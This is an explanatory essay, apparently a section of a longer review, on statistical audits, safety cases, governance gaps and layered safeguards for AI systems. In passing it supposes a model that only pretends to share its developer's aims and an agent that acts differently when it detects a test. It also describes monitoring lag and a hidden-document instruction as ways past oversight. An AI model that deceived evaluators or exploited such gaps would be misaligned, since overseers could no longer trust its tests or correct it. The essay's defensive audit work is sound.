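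People who build AI products often check only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each one after seeing the last result and stopping when they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests are invalid for such audits, because someone who recalculates the p-value after every case will eventually find a "significant" fault even in a sound system. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) work out what these audits can still establish.

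They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs, 5% in their experiments, and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold q. The audit tests two competing hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that there is no failure mode.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's way of choosing cases will lead to a failure mode within a budget of m cases and stay on failing groups from then on.

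Rejecting the model's hypothesis means that the system has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's hypothesis means that the system has passed this particular audit. Both hypotheses are false if the system has a failure mode that the auditor's strategy misses.

The auditor tests the model's hypothesis by betting against it:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Pick a group that looks weak, and an accuracy g below q that the group might have.
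3. Draw a random case from the group and score the system's answer. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by (1 − g)/(1 − q), and a right answer multiplies it by g/q.
4. If the stake reaches 20, conclude that a failure mode exists. Otherwise, return to step 2 with any group and any g.

With q = 0.85 and g = 0.5, a wrong answer multiplies the stake by 3.33 and a right one by 0.59. If the system's true accuracy on the group is exactly 85%, the average factor is 0.15 × 3.33 + 0.85 × 0.59 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses on average. So no betting strategy can profit on average from a system that is at least 85% accurate on every group, and a stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit is called "anytime-valid" because it holds whenever the audit stops, and it also holds however the auditor chooses the groups. The answers wrong, right,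 wrong, wrong take the stake to 3.33, 1.96, 6.54 and 21.8, so four cases can be enough to pass 20.

The choice of g matters a lot. On a group with 75% accuracy, which is below the threshold, repeated bets at g = 0.5 lose money in the long run, while bets at g = 0.75 make money but need about 90 cases to reach 20. The best-performing version that Zhou and colleagues tested estimates g from earlier answers and spreads the initial stake over many possible starting times, so that losses do not use it up while the auditor is still learning where the system is weak.

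Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can do better than chance before the budget m runs out, because a strategy that has found nothing so far may still succeed. After that, the auditor switches to betting that accuracy is above q. With q = 0.85 and bets at 0.95, a pass requires at least 27 correct answers in a row.

They ran two main experiments, using an automated auditor that learned from each answer which inputs the system was likely to get wrong.

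| | Science questions | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 448 questions, with simulated right and wrong answers | 2,268 comparisons of a language model's extractions with human ones |
| Threshold q | 85% | 83% |
| Where accuracy was low | Chemistry | 11 of 28 categories |
| Budget m | 40 | 40 |
| Most cases allowed | 250 | 400 |
| Repetitions | 100 | 40 |

In both experiments, the adaptive auditor found failure modes more often than auditors with a fixed plan. The fixed plans often passed flawed science systems. Those passes were correct as audit results, but they would mislead anyone who took them as evidence that the systems were sound. An auditor who already knew where the science system was weak needed only 15 to 25 cases. When there was no failure mode, no method reported one, and adaptive audits took longer than fixed ones to pass the system.

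The clinical notes are the stronger evidence for the method. The language model agreed with people on 88% of all comparisons, so it would have passed a test of average accuracy, although agreement was as low as 58% in one category. The failure in the science experiment was easier to detect. Chemistry questions made up 42% of the total, and the most degraded version of the system got at most 40% of them right. Its overall accuracy was therefore at most 75%, so a plain random sample could also have refuted the model's hypothesis.

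An audit of this kind can find common failures with few tests, but it can't certify that failures are rare. At a threshold of 99.9%, a pass requires at least 2,995 correct answers, in line with the 3/n rule. The audit also leaves out any failing group too small to count, such as one that makes up 1% of inputs. A full proof of soundness requires a strategy that is certain to eventually find any failure mode that exists, and a budget that grows without limit.

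### Auditing a system in use

Zhou and colleagues assume that the system and its population of inputs stay the same during the audit. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that both change after release. They propose treating properties such as fairness and safety as constraints, continuously estimating the risk that the deployed system violates each one, and intervening when that risk exceeds a set level. This is a position paper without new experiments, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work.

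The betting procedure looks for a group on which one version of a system fails, while the risk-based audit tracks whether the system still meets a requirement with its current users. Betting needs a correct score for every case, but once the system is in use, the right answers needed for scoring may arrive late or never.

Vadlamani and colleagues also show how much an audit's result depends on the wording of the constraint. ProPublica, a news organisation, argued in 2016 that COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending, was biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than others. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, based on how often its predictions were correct in each group. A later auditing tool confirmed both claims. Better statistics could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides had tested different constraints. Researchers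 auditing for safety often have no written constraint to test.

An operator could combine the proposals by drawing a random sample of real tasks each week, as the grid method described earlier does for each window, having people score it, and betting on the results. The operator could then check the stake at any time without invalidating the test. A failure too rare to appear in a weekly sample would still go unnoticed.

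### What a safety case records

Someone has to combine such results with the assumptions behind them. In nuclear power and aviation, engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) sketch one for an advanced AI model. Its top goal is that the model does not lead to catastrophe. Under this goal, the argument addresses two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims, and one that helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, it lists controls during development, at release and afterwards, and links each control to evidence. A separate hazard log records known dangers and who is dealing with them, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

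A good safety case also includes the conditions under which its argument would fail. Safety engineers call evidence of such a failure a defeater. For the file-deleting agent and the claim that it fails on fewer than 5% of tasks at work, part of the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Support | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The 3,000 test tasks were independent | Record of how the auditor drew them | Most tasks came from a few templates |
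| No kind of task is more than 50 times as common at work as in testing | Comparison with a sample of real tasks | One kind makes up 3% of real tasks and 1 in 2,000 test tasks |
| The agent behaves the same in tests and at work | Matched tasks with and without signs of a test | It asks before deleting more often when it sees signs of a test |
| The tested system is the one in use | Version numbers of the model, prompt and tools | Any of these has changed |

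Casper and Mindermann recommend that evaluation reports include much of this information, such as the system's version, the test environment, and the assumptions that connect test behaviour to real risk.

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. A case written after development can easily become a rubber stamp. Their own sketch shows where the evidence would have to go, but it doesn't establish that any model is safe.

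### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders can judge an argument about safety only if they know who has to act when an assumption fails. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for this information in the safety policies, reports and laws that apply to leading AI developers. From these they reconstructed a typical company that uses a coding agent internally, and applied three methods from other safety-critical industries. They found that the public record describes monitoring and access controls in some detail but leaves gaps in who is responsible for them:

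- It names nobody who keeps the access rules up to date, assesses catastrophic risks and writes the quarterly summaries, has the power to pause or restrict the agent, or reports incidents.
- It describes four safeguards, including restricted environments and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the rules they enforce.
- It names someone who can expand the agent's use, but nobody who can reduce it.

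Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may have these people on staff. But the risk assessments and summaries correspond to legal duties, so outsiders should be able to check them.

Figures on how well the safeguards work are also missing. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report how much of the agent's activity they monitor, how long they take to act on an alert, how many code changes each reviewer has to handle, and how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated. These figures matter because a safeguard can work as designed and still act too late. If monitoring lags by 30 minutes, an agent that issues a command every ten seconds will issue 180 more before anyone sees the first. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because full figures could help attackers.

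The other papers contain less about disclosure by developers. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that competition is making companies more secretive about their data and model designs. Feakins and colleagues note that developers already publish test results and safety reports, which could provide information for a hazard log. But they point out that the safety-case literature has little evidence about decisions made during training.

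### The case for borrowing from control theory

Control engineers already have a way of stating what a system must tolerate and checking it during operation. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, adapt it to AI. They describe any AI system by P(Y|X), the probability of each output Y given an input X, and define three properties:

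- Robustness means that P(Y|X) stays the same when certain factors, such as sensor noise, vary within stated ranges.
- Sensitivity means that P(Y|X) changes by a required amount when other factors change. A self-driving car, for instance, should respond to a child on the pavement who begins to behave differently.
- Stability applies to systems with memory. After a disturbance, P(Y|X) must not change by more in one step than it did in the step before.

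The first two definitions require a developer to write down which changes should matter and which should not, so a tester can look for a counterexample. The definition of stability is too weak because it allows a system to keep changing by the same amount forever, or by ever smaller amounts that still add up to a large change. Rohrs and colleagues tested an adaptive controller under a constant disturbance, and its gain rose in shrinking steps like these until the loop became unstable. The proposal is conceptual, and Ullrich and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

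Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, borrow the idea of a contract, in which a component guarantees a property as long as a stated assumption holds. They argue that a single safeguard can't cover an agent, because the information it would need becomes available at different times. They therefore propose three layers, each of which assumes what the previous one guarantees. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes its surroundings. The second checks current conditions and blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third monitors movement and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

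If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three hold together with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Three layers at 99% safety each give at least 97% overall, even if their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues also give a formula that adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. They present it as a tighter lower bound, but it is an upper bound. If a single fault made all three layers fail together in 10% of tasks, the formula would put safety at 100% or more, when the true figure is 90%. This error matters because the layers may rely on the same language model and so share its faults.

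Both proposals make assumptions explicit, which helps an auditor refute them. But Ullrich and colleagues point out that a controller can choose its commands to steer a process, whereas an AI system mostly must accept the inputs it receives. Three objections to the transfer follow from such differences.

### Dimensions nobody listed

Without a linear model, an auditor has no general reason to leave most combinations of inputs untested. A general-purpose agent's behavior might depend on the wording of a request, the contents of a file or the order of events, and nobody can list every such factor in advance. Bensalem and colleagues accept that designers cannot list all the ways an agent might fail. Ullrich and colleagues' definition of robustness covers only the factors someone has specified.

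Restricting what the agent can do is better than trying to complete the list. If a customer-service agent is limited to 100 refunds a day of up to $50 each, it can lose at most $5,000 a day through refunds, whatever customers write. The cap is an actuator limit, like a motor's maximum thrust, but here the limit protects the system. The cap doesn't prevent harm from what the agent says, such as bad medical advice.

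Re-auditing can add dimensions that matter, and sampling can bound how much of deployment lies outside the tests. If reviewers examine 300 random tasks from the agent's work and find none of an untested kind, such tasks make up at most about 1% of the total, with 95% confidence. Adding this to the earlier 5% gives a bound of 6%, with at least 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. But reviewers can only compare tasks on dimensions they have thought of, so a task with an instruction hidden in a document could look ordinary to them. If the auditor discloses which dimensions the tests varied, other people may notice what is missing.

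### Requests nobody expected

Mandrioli and colleagues suggested treating inputs outside a controller's design scope as invalid, but this works only if something keeps those inputs out. A public chatbot accepts any text, and its users have not agreed to a list of valid requests. Vadlamani and colleagues ask what it would mean to audit a system only for use "within reason", but give no general answer. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by Ullrich and colleagues, requires providers of high-risk systems to address "reasonably foreseeable" risks as well as known ones, so a request outside the intended use may still count.

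A developer can restrict use by having the system refuse requests outside its scope or pass them to a person. The filter that identifies these requests becomes part of the system, so it needs testing too. If 5% of requests are out of scope and the filter catches 90% of them, the remaining 0.5% of all requests still reach an agent that nobody has tested on such requests. A refusal can also do harm, for example when a user in a mental-health crisis writes to a shopping assistant. The system therefore needs requirements for how it responds to out-of-scope requests, and the audit needs to cover them.

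Regular re-audits can include unexpected requests that real users have made, although the first users to make those requests will not benefit. Disclosing the intended scope helps careful customers choose a suitable product, but it does not stop people from using the product outside that scope, just as warnings in Tesla's manuals did not stop drivers from using Full Self-Driving in glare and fog.

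### Changes after the audit

A motor wears out gradually, but a developer can replace a language model overnight. New tools, a rewritten prompt or a longer memory can also change an agent's behaviour. Bensalem and colleagues write that the structure of their contracts still holds after a change of model, but developers must re-estimate the probabilities from new runs. Carlucci and colleagues add that the safeguards may also be out of date, because developers calibrated them to the previous model. Smaller changes also accumulate, such as permission-rule exceptions that nobody withdraws.

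The owner can restrict use to the audited combination of model, prompt and tools, and treat the claim as void after any change. This is practical for a narrow agent whose owner controls all its parts, but an agent that browses the web or depends on another company's service can encounter new conditions even if its own software stays the same.

Re-auditing a system that is updated weekly, at 3,000 trials per version, takes 156,000 trials a year. Even if each of the 52 versions failed slightly more than 0.1% of the time, two or three would probably still pass without a failure. The betting procedure has to restart from a stake of 1 for each version, because the earlier results came from a different system. Running the old and new versions side by side, as in the tests of the collision-warning system ACAS X, takes less work and can find faults that an update has introduced, but it gives no bound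 on the failure rate.

Customers can check whether a claim still applies to the system they are using if the audit report lists the exact versions tested and the changes that would invalidate the results. They also need the developer to announce updates, including changes to hidden prompts and safeguards. If the details are too sensitive to publish, an outside auditor with confidential access could check whether the current system is still the one that passed.
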